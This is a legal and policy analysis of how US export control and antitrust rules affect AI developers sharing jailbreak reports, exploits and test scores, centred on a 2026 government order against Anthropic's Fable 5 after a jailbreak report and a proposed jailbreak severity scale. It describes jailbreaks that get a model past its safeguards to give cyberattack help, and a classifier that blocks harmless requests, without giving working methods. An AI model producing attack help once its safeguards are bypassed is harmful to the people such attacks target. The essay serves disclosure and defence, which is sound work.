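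Many security teams share a flaw privately, wait for a fix, and then publish. It is unclear whether the exclusion covers the waiting period. BIS lets a company delay publication briefly to protect patent rights, and lets a research sponsor check that a paper doesn't reveal the sponsor's secrets, but the text doesn't mention delays for fixing a flaw. A developer could argue that it remains free to publish at any time and has only chosen to wait. BIS could answer that the developer has decided to "restrict or protect" the result, which is enough to end the exclusion. The developer's argument is stronger if it has set a publication date and weaker if it has promised the recipients to stay silent until they agree.

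Two narrower rules may allow some sharing. A researcher can send an unpublished manuscript to journal reviewers, conference organizers or people doing fundamental research, provided they intend to make it public if it is accepted. A rival's product security team usually belongs to none of these groups. Companies can also release EAR99 information, and some listed technology, while developing a standard that they intend to publish. This could cover joint work on a common jailbreak test, but not work on most attack techniques that BIS controls.

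### License exceptions

When no exclusion applies and the control list requires a license, the sender may qualify for a license exception, a standing permission that needs no application. The most relevant one here is License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports), which covers the tools and technology connected with intrusion software and allows their export to most countries.

ACE does not cover exports to embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea, or to most government recipients in a longer list of countries that includes China. Private recipients in China are usually excluded too, except for vulnerability disclosure, incident response and deemed exports. A Chinese citizen who works for an American company in California can therefore often receive what the company could not send to an ordinary business in Shanghai. ACE also does not apply if the sender knows, or has reason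 to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without the system owner's permission.

ACE does not cover codebreaking or chemical and biological technology. For codebreaking, License Exception ENC covers many encryption items and includes a provision for foreign employees of American companies who need the items for internal work. Some of its other provisions require the exporter to submit the item to BIS first, which makes them poorly suited to urgent warnings.

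### Penalties

BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company meant to break the rules. The maximum for each violation is $374,474 (as adjusted for inflation in 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also take away a company's export privileges. Willful violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million each and up to 20 years in prison for individuals.

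An honest mistake about export rules can be expensive. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of its transactions. BIS found that the company's compliance staff had used the wrong legal test to decide whether machines assembled in South Korea counted as American. Cadence, a design software company, pleaded guilty to a crime and paid $140 million in combined penalties and forfeitures over sales connected to a Chinese military university. Bosch disclosed its own violations, paid about $36 million and avoided prosecution.

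Those companies sold valuable products, often to customers with ties to the Chinese military or to Huawei. A free jailbreak report has no transaction value to double, so the maximum penalty would be the fixed amount. If a company wrongly sent one controlled file to 40 foreign engineers and BIS counted each release separately, the maximum would be about $15 million. BIS would probably not seek anything close to that from a company trying to close a security hole, and no such case appears to exist. But company lawyers have to advise on what BIS could do, and the bureau has asked Congress for $215 million more in 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team.

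### A worked example

Suppose a developer in Seattle finds a jailbreak that probably works on a San Francisco company's model. During testing, the developer's own model also produces an exploit for a widely used program. The developer considers sending the San Francisco company the jailbreak report, the exploit and, to help reproduce the result, its own model's weights. The recipient's security team includes a Chinese citizen in California on a work visa and several British citizens in London. None of them works for a government or a blacklisted organization.

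| What the developer sends | Chinese citizen in California | British staff in London |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts and success rates | No license | No license |
| A model's answer with unpublished technology for making a listed pathogen | License very likely needed | Depends on the pathogen and the control entry |
| A memo on how to develop the exploit | No license if the team is responsible for a fix; otherwise ACE probably applies | Same |
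| Source code of a tool that builds exploits | A deemed export; ACE probably applies | An export; ACE probably applies |
| The same tool as object code | Not a deemed export | An export; ACE probably applies |
| Weights of a general-purpose model | Probably no license, unless BIS has sent a letter | Same |

If the Chinese engineer had a green card, the whole middle column would read "no license", because green card holders aren't foreign persons, and sending technology or software to someone in the United States is an export only if the recipient is a foreign person. If one of the Londoners were a Chinese citizen instead, the office would have to check the rules on deemed reexports.

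The EAR thus allow a great deal of sharing. Even most of item 4 can probably go to both places without an application to BIS, though few developers would send their weights to a rival. But the lawyer has to classify each part of the package separately and find out who will read it. The Seattle developer doesn't know the immigration status of another company's staff and can't easily ask. It could reasonably send the controlled parts to one named American contact, with a note on how it classified them, and let the San Francisco company decide which colleagues may see them. This works best if both companies agree on the procedure beforehand.

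A company that keeps foreign nationals off its security team to avoid export control problems risks breaking federal law, which forbids some kinds of citizenship discrimination in hiring. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export compliance checks had discriminated against noncitizens. Excluding foreign nationals would also deprive the team of some good engineers.

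The easiest step is to split the message. The prompts, which the other company needs most urgently, can go to everyone immediately. The exploit can go to the maker of the vulnerable program under the vulnerability disclosure carve-out, and the San Francisco company may never need the exploit.

### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing its unreleased models. The weaknesses are mathematical, so updating a single program cannot remove them. The companies reported them to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They made the discoveries separately, and their statement does not indicate that either showed the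 other how its attack works.

Anthropic treated earlier findings very differently. In July it published Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use. Once the explanation was public, the EAR no longer applied to it. (Published codebreaking software can still be subject to the EAR unless it meets extra conditions for its source code.)

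The December methods are unpublished, and the companies have restricted them for security reasons, so the fundamental research exclusion almost certainly doesn't apply. Consulting the government doesn't restore the exclusion, because under BIS's rules, research that someone voluntarily submits for government review counts as intended for publication only when they release it in line with that review. The methods could stop being subject to the EAR if the companies later publish them.

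A mathematical insight is less certain to be controlled technology, because the codebreaking entries are about products and an insight is not one. However, a programmer would need a method for defeating a cipher to build codebreaking software, so such a method fits naturally under 5E002. A program that carries out the attack would probably fall under 5D002. The fact that a particular algorithm is weak is less likely to count as technology, since knowing it isn't enough to exploit the weakness, but the companies still have good reason to keep it secret.

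Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to compare methods, perhaps to learn whether they had found the same weakness. A meeting in San Francisco between American citizens and green-card holders would not be an export. If the methods are controlled, sharing them there with a mathematician on a work visa would be a deemed export. License Exception ENC might permit it, but neither company would want to share information this sensitive without being sure. The same problem exists inside each company. A foreign researcher who took part in the discovery already knows the method, but explaining it to a second foreign researcher could be a release.

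The companies could also cooperate without exchanging methods. Both are strengthening safeguards so that their models don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Each would benefit from knowing what kinds of request the other blocks, and a company can describe those without explaining an attack. The government can also act as a go-between. The Record reported that British officials confirmed the discovery as new and valid after a US briefing. An American company that wanted to brief the British itself would first have had to work out whether it needed a license.

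### China's draft controls

Chinese law also matters when a warning has to cross between the United States and China. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover deploying a restricted model abroad but not giving foreigners access through a website or app. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, so Chinese developers, like American ones, could find it easier to publish a warning than to share it privately. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. A jailbreak prompt might not be on either country's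 list, but lawyers in both countries would have to agree that it wasn't before a Chinese developer could show an American one how an attack on their models worked.

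## The export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government used export control law to force Anthropic's two newest models offline. Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known use of that law against a particular frontier model. The order followed a jailbreak report from another company. Developers who find a flaw in another developer's model now have to consider both whether they can legally report it and what the government might do with the report.

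### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

Within two days, Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and produced information useful for a cyberattack. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, promptly told the company. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they suggested he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that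 day, and also expressed concern about the hacking abilities of other companies' frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

On June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. By Anthropic's account, they called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national could access either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

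Anthropic's technical staff met officials in Washington over the following days. On June 26 Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for a list of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### The legal basis for the letter

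An is-informed letter lets BIS impose a license requirement on one company immediately, without publishing a rule. The Commerce Department had often used such letters to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains, but this one applied to every foreign person in the world.

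Lutnick cited two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1) is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR. It authorizes interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a license for a specific export when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China and Russia.

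The second provision is an unusual basis for a worldwide order. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual grounds for concern about foreign military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for restricting people from every country on that basis.

The first provision raises a procedural question. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the same statute sets out for identifying emerging technologies. Their letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), also asked what evidence Commerce had relied on. In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but they don't have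 to approve an is-informed letter.

The most serious objection is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS concluded that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked that power. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the requirement a week later, leaving little for a court to block.

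Legal opinion on the order was divided. Three days after it was issued, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that it had at least a plausible legal framework. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had access to the letter's text, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground."

The case for covering Anthropic's own foreign employees was stronger. Lutnick's requirement expressly included deemed exports, so it applied to staff in San Francisco who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. Some employees also work directly with the models' weights, which is more clearly a release than sending prompts.

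As Rozenshtein warned, the requirement could shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak in Fable 5's safeguards. The June 26 letter lifted it for Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Both products were built on the same model, so it isn't clear how an engineer was supposed to apply that distinction.

### The dispute over severity

Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report and tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, which Fable 5's safeguards blocked as a precaution.

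The government saw a much greater danger. According to Rozenshtein, White House adviser David Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach the level at which the government would treat them as national security threats.

Many security experts sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, wrote that "It's not a jailbreak" and that defenders need the capabilities the report described (quoted in Ma (2026), *'It's not a jailbreak'*). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, urged Lutnick in an open letter to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's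 Claude Mythos 5*.

Anthropic had an interest in the result of its tests, but others can repeat them on public models. The tests are good evidence that the specific findings in Amazon's report were not dangerous. If a Chinese model could produce the same results, keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 would not have denied those results to China. The tests are weaker evidence about what the same technique might have made Fable 5 do on harder tasks.

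Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He did not give the evaluation's results. The National Security Agency had also been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, and Anthropic had offered Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China, according to reporting that Herrera and Nolan summarize. The jailbreak may therefore have been only the last of several reasons for the order, and a similar report about another company's model might not lead to a recall.

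Anthropic fixed the reported flaw anyway by training a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

### Whether the letter covered information about the models

Lutnick's requirement applied to exports of "the Mythos or Fable models", according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That wording does not include technical information about the models. BIS normally lists a product separately from the technology for developing it, as it does with hacking tools, so the natural reading is that jailbreak reports stayed under the ordinary rules.

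Suppose Amazon had sent Anthropic a second report on June 20, and an Indian engineer working at Anthropic on a visa had opened it. The engineer could have read the prompts and success rates without a license, but testing the prompts on Fable 5 would have required one, because the letter treated access to the model as an export.

While the letter was in force, Anthropic also needed a license to let a foreign engineer at another company reproduce a finding through supervised access. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic would still have needed permission to let the institute's foreign staff check the repair.

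More detailed information is harder to classify. If BIS considers a model to be "technology" in its own right, a full description of how the model works might count as part of that technology. Rozenshtein also thought the government wanted to control dangerous outputs. If so, a transcript containing attack code could need a license. The ordinary rules already restrict some such transcripts. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not refer to individual outputs.

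Lutnick threatened criminal as well as civil penalties. A cautious lawyer at Anthropic might well have held back everything except the prompts until BIS confirmed what the letter meant. But the letter was addressed only to Anthropic, so Amazon could apparently still send its own findings to other companies under the usual rules.

### Will companies still report flaws in a rival's model?

Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak before Jassy told the government. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request.

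A company that finds a flaw in a rival's model can tell the rival, tell the government or keep quiet. Since June 2026, it has known that telling the government might take the rival's product off the market. That gives a direct competitor a reason to report the flaw to the government, and perhaps to exaggerate it. The law also makes it easier to tell the government than to tell the rival. Antitrust law's protection for lobbying generally covers a report to the government unless the report is a sham, and describing a flaw to an American official in Washington is not normally an export. A message to the rival's security team lacks that antitrust protection and may be an export.

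Amazon's position was different because it owns part of Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models. The recall hurt Amazon's business, and one of its engineers told Herrera and Nolan that employees were joking that the company had "snitched". Another cloud provider that found a flaw in a model it sells might tell only the developer, or put less in writing.

Developers may also become more guarded. According to Ma, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said the day after the shutdown that AI companies might become less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with the government. A developer might also limit outside testing if it thinks a single bad result could get its product shut down. Nobody appears to have measured whether either has happened.

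Developers now have a strong reason to act quickly on the security reports they receive. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Anthropic has since invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws, and said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. These changes may not be enough. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks.

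The most likely result is that companies will send more reports to the government and write more carefully to each other. But this is only one episode, and Amazon and Anthropic were cooperating on a way to judge jailbreaks before the month ended.

### A common scale for jailbreaks

When the dispute began, the AI industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

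| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same thing | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for one narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes specialist knowledge | The technique is already public |

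The four scores together give a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had gotten a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could, it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw.

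If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would have scored at or near CJS-0. The government might still have disagreed, for instance by arguing that the technique could do more than Amazon had shown. With a common scale, the two sides would at least have had to say which criterion they disagreed about. The score would be more convincing if someone other than the model's developer assigned it.

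The scale also rewards private reporting, because a technique scores zero on discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and gets the full score if it is posted online. Export control law can instead encourage publication.

Exchanging severity scores should raise little antitrust concern, because the scores describe flaws rather than business plans. But the partners also want the framework to cover how developers should respond to a jailbreak. If developers promised each other to withdraw any model with a CJS-4 flaw, they would be agreeing to restrict output, even if only briefly. So far Anthropic has described only its own plans, which include starting work on temporary protections as soon as it confirms one of the most severe jailbreaks.

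In November the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) proposed its own rating system, which grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). These criteria are very close to Anthropic's, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all belong to the FMF, so the new system probably builds on the earlier draft. The FMF's involvement also brings in OpenAI and Meta, which Anthropic had not named as partners.

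### What Anthropic promised the government

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The detailed terms are not public. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances change or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as quoted by Spencer Fane. The letter set no criteria for reimposing it and gave Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal.

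Anthropic's own announcement contains more about sharing. The company promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to give officials the safeguards it builds in response so they can test them. It would also send the government its threat reports before publishing them and take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws, since named Gold Eagle. It would give officials early access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Anthropic also offered staff and computing power for joint research, and said it would work with other companies toward a voluntary security standard.

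Other developers are under similar pressure. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, though it is not known to have received an export control letter. Kessler told the House committee that developers now know BIS can restrict a model's spread if they ignore the voluntary process in the June executive order.

Most of this information would go from a developer to the government. Anthropic did not promise to warn other developers about a jailbreak that might work on their models, and it did not say in its announcement whether officials may pass on such a warning. If Anthropic reported a flaw that also affected Google's models, Google might still have to wait for Anthropic's lawyers to approve a separate message.

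## What written guidance could say, and who could issue it

Anthropic's lawyers could clear a warning to Google much faster if they had a page of official guidance covering that situation. The Justice Department and the FTC issued similar guidance for ordinary cybersecurity in April 2014, and several proposals for AI build on it.

### The 2014 statement on cybersecurity

The Justice Department and FTC issued the *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* in response to companies that hesitated to warn competitors about hackers. It covers incident reports, alerts, "threat signatures" (patterns that software uses to recognize a particular attack) and "indicators" such as malicious web addresses, pieces of code and the email addresses that attacks come from.

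The agencies applied the rule of reason. They said they would count the purpose of the sharing, which is nearly always to protect networks, in its favor. They also found that sharing threat signatures was unlikely to help anyone raise prices or offer customers less. A threat signature is a string of data that identifies a piece of malware, so a competitor who receives it learns nothing about prices, output or business plans. The agencies concluded that "properly designed" sharing of this kind should not raise antitrust concerns.

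The FTC and DOJ kept some discretion in their policy statement. They called the analysis "intensely fact-driven" and wrote that companies that use an exchange as a cover for fixing prices get no protection. Venable, a law firm, noted in *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) that the statement offered no safe harbor, meaning a defined set of conditions under which a company knows it is protected from liability. The firm doubted that the statement would lead to much more sharing.

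It's debatable how much AI security information the statement covers. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, told the agencies that it covers items like signatures and network addresses but doesn't adequately cover jailbreaks or data poisoning. That is partly right, but the agencies also quoted a broad definition of a cybersecurity threat, which includes manipulating an information system or impairing its integrity. Jailbreaks manipulate a model and data poisoning impairs one, so a lawyer could fairly easily argue that the definition includes both.

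Distillation indicators seem to fit too, since the agencies named source email addresses and source IP addresses. But the agencies were thinking of addresses that send malware, whereas a distillation operator's address belongs to a paying customer. A score on a dangerous-capability test fits worst, because it describes what a product can do and no attack has taken place.

### The electric power letter

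The agencies relied on a single earlier case about cybersecurity. In October 2000 the Justice Department (2000) sent the nonprofit Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge proposed conduct. EPRI wanted energy companies to exchange security practices and details of weaknesses in the specific equipment and software products they used. The companies would share test results, proposed fixes and any problems with those fixes, and might later add real-time reports of attacks.

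The security information that the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) proposed to have companies exchange is much closer to a jailbreak report than a malware signature is. The Justice Department replied that it was not inclined to sue, and that the exchange might help competition if it lowered security costs and consumers benefited. The department relied on EPRI's promises that participants would not exchange prices, capacity or future plans, that nobody would recommend for or against a particular vendor's product, and that each company would make its own purchasing decisions.

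The FMF resembles EPRI in being a nonprofit that runs a technical exchange with written limits on use. A lawyer who wanted to rely on the letter would still have to explain some differences:

- EPRI's core members discussed flaws in products they had bought. AI developers would mostly discuss flaws in products they sell in competition with one another.
- EPRI opened its program on equal terms to every company directly involved in producing or delivering energy. Only six companies can use the FMF's channel.
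- EPRI ruled out discussions of future product innovation. The FMF treats capabilities of concern as one of its three categories, and the most useful warnings about them involve unreleased models.

The first two differences probably wouldn't concern the department much in the case of jailbreaks. Because of the third, the letter's approval doesn't cover an unreleased test score.

The agencies also cited 1998 letters about exchanges of information on the Year 2000 computer bug. In one, the department approved the exchange but said it would be concerned if participants used it to swap prices or agreed not to deal with certain suppliers. The same distinction would work for lists of suspicious accounts.

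### The missing guidelines

Companies could also consult the Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors, which the FTC and Justice Department issued in 2000. The agencies withdrew them on December 11, 2024, after a 3–2 FTC vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024). The agencies' *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors* gives the reasons: courts had decided many important cases since 2000, the guidelines did not address technologies such as AI, and they risked "creating safe harbors that have no basis in federal antitrust statutes". The agencies advised companies to read the statutes and the cases instead.

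In a footnote, the agencies kept the 2014 cybersecurity statement in force and repeated its conclusion. That helps AI developers, but the 2014 statement took most of its reasoning from the 2000 guidelines and also cited older documents on health care and patent licensing that the agencies have withdrawn or replaced. A lawyer can still quote the conclusion but will find it harder to predict how the agencies would extend it to a kind of information they have never discussed.

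The agencies' new leaders wanted to restore guidelines, and on February 23, 2026, the FTC and the Justice Department asked the public what a replacement should contain. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson said that the previous administration had acted out of "spite and resentment" and left millions of businesses without guidance. The request mentioned information sharing, algorithmic pricing and joint licensing as possible topics, but not AI security. The agencies later extended the comment deadline from April 24 to May 21 (Justice Department, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment*, 2026).

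Many respondents raised AI security anyway. Just Security lists RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Law Reform Institute, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center among those who urged the agencies to give guidance on it. Anthropic had already asked regulators in June 2023 to explain what safety coordination the antitrust laws allow.

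Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, makes one of the more detailed proposals in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*. Abbott wants the agencies to list types of AI collaboration that they "ordinarily will not challenge", including joint research, safety standards and some information sharing. The list would exclude agreements on prices, output or customers, and any exchange of sensitive business information that the project doesn't need. The proposed safe harbor for information sharing covers comparisons of privacy, security and data portability tools. The proposal addresses signs of abuse separately, under safety standards, so the agencies would need to add a clear category for attack warnings.

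The Competitive Enterprise Institute asked for a broader safe harbor that would cover AI safety as well as security, including hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. This goes too far, because customers choose models partly for their accuracy, and developers who work on hallucinations together could end up competing less on quality. A more useful suggestion was to tie the safe harbor to technical documents such as the taxonomy of attacks on AI that the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in March 2025. The antitrust agencies could then use an existing definition of a jailbreak rather than write their own.

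Other comments proposed changes that would do little for frontier developers, or urged caution. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations* asked the agencies to restore the 2000 guidelines' safe harbor for companies with a combined market share of up to 20%, and to add another, with a 25% limit, for joint research. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum together almost certainly exceed both limits in the market for frontier models. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Provides Comprehensive Analysis of Competitor Collaborations to FTC and DOJ* (2026) warned that collaborations can hide per se violations.

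The attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia commented jointly, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Federal guidelines would not bind these attorneys general.

In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the agencies as still updating the guidelines. As of early December 2026 they do not appear to have published a draft, more than nine months after asking for comments and almost two years after withdrawing the previous guidelines.

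### Safe, conditional and unsafe categories

A new statement would be most useful if an engineer could look up a piece of information and see whether to send it. The table below sorts the four test items, along with release dates, prices and customer terms. "Safe" means guidance could allow the exchange without special conditions, and "unsafe" means guidance should leave it unprotected, though a court might still find it lawful. An answer is marked "text" if an existing rule, official statement or business review letter gives it fairly directly, and "inference" if it extends such a text to something its writers did not discuss. The export answers assume that no recipient is in an embargoed country or on a government blacklist.

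| Information | Antitrust | Export control | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts and success rates (item 1) | Safe (inference) | Safe (inference) | Launch plans make it riskier under antitrust law, and a model's dangerous answers can make it a controlled export. Remove both. |
| Network addresses from a distillation campaign (item 2) | Safe (inference) | Safe (text) | An address that identifies an ordinary business customer needs the same care as account details. |
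| Account details from a distillation campaign (item 2) | Conditional (inference) | Safe (text) | Include only accounts the sender has investigated, and let a neutral intermediary compare coded lists. |
| An unreleased model's test score (item 3) | Conditional at best (inference) | Safe for a bare score (inference) | Warn that models are nearing a danger threshold, without the score or the model's name. Have counsel attend any discussion. |
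| Exploit code, or a memo on how to write it (item 4) | Safe (inference) | Conditional (text) | Send it to whoever can fix the flaw, and screen other recipients by nationality and location. |
| Model weights (item 4) | Conditional (inference) | Probably safe (inference), unless BIS has sent a letter (text) | Offer supervised access to the model instead. |
| Future release dates | Unsafe (text) | Safe (text) | Remove them, or wait until the company has announced them. |
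| Current or future prices | Unsafe (text) | Safe (text) | Remove them. State an attack's cost in queries. |
| Customer terms | Unsafe (text for discounts, inference for the rest) | Safe (text) | Remove them. Describe the type of use that exposed the flaw. |

Most of the antitrust answers about security information are inferences, while official text directly supports most of the answers about business information. Companies therefore have clear official warnings about what to leave out but much less official reassurance about what they may send. A short statement could fix this by confirming the answers in the first two rows.

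A statement could also give examples, as Abbott suggests. One might describe a developer sending a rival the prompts for a jailbreak, and the rival replying that its own model has the same weakness. Another might describe five developers having the FMF compare coded lists of accounts each had caught, then each deciding alone whether to close an account. A third might add a promise by all five to close every matching account, and explain that the promise takes the arrangement outside the guidance.

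Such examples would also save time. A company could build a form with fields for the prompts, the public model tested, the success rate and the severity, and have its lawyers approve the form once. Engineers could then send most reports without waiting for a lawyer.

Guidance could approve giving security staff a less precise warning instead of the test score itself. A lawyer in the room helps prevent careless remarks but doesn't make the score less sensitive, and an intermediary can't reliably hide which developer it came from when there are so few.

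### Why antitrust guidance leaves the export question open

Neither Abbott nor the Competitive Enterprise Institute mentions export control, understandably, since they were commenting to antitrust agencies. But the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the FTC can't issue an export license or interpret the EAR for BIS. Suppose they published a statement approving everything in the antitrust column above, including the memo on how to write an exploit. A developer that emailed the memo to five rivals would have no reason to fear either agency, but it would still need to know the nationality and location of everyone who opened it.

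The usual antitrust precautions don't help with export control and may add work. If the FMF passes on a controlled memo, each FMF employee who reads it is another recipient, as is a lawyer who joins the call to keep the conversation away from prices. Deleting the launch date from a report doesn't change its technical content. Sending the memo only to one American contact at each rival would settle most of the export question, but it could create an antitrust problem if that contact also helps decide when the rival releases its models.

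Meserole asked Congress for guidance under both laws, and BIS would have to supply the export half. Published answers to a few questions would clear up much of the doubt:

- Are jailbreak prompts software, technology or neither?
- Does a hidden instruction that makes an AI agent copy its user's files count as intrusion software?
- If a developer keeps a research finding private only until someone fixes the flaw, does the finding still qualify as fundamental research?
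- When two developers' agents rely on the same vulnerable program, may one explain the flaw to the other under the carve-out for vulnerability disclosure?
- Are model weights technology, software or something else?

BIS could answer the first question with little harm to national security, since a jailbreak prompt would probably need no license for most recipients however BIS classified it. The question about intrusion software is harder because, if BIS says yes, tools that generate such instructions may need a license or an exception, and many security companies use these tools to test their customers' systems.

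Where the rules do require a license, a new license exception can remove the requirement, which an explanation of the rules can't do. The exception might let developers exchange specified security information, including codebreaking methods and transcripts from biology tests, provided that each recipient works on defense, stores the material securely and does not pass it on. BIS would have good reason to keep the exception narrow. A method for breaking a widely used cipher is valuable to a foreign intelligence service, and a foreign engineer who learns it in California can take that knowledge back to their own country. It might be sensible to exclude the most dangerous methods and leave the government to pass on warnings about them.

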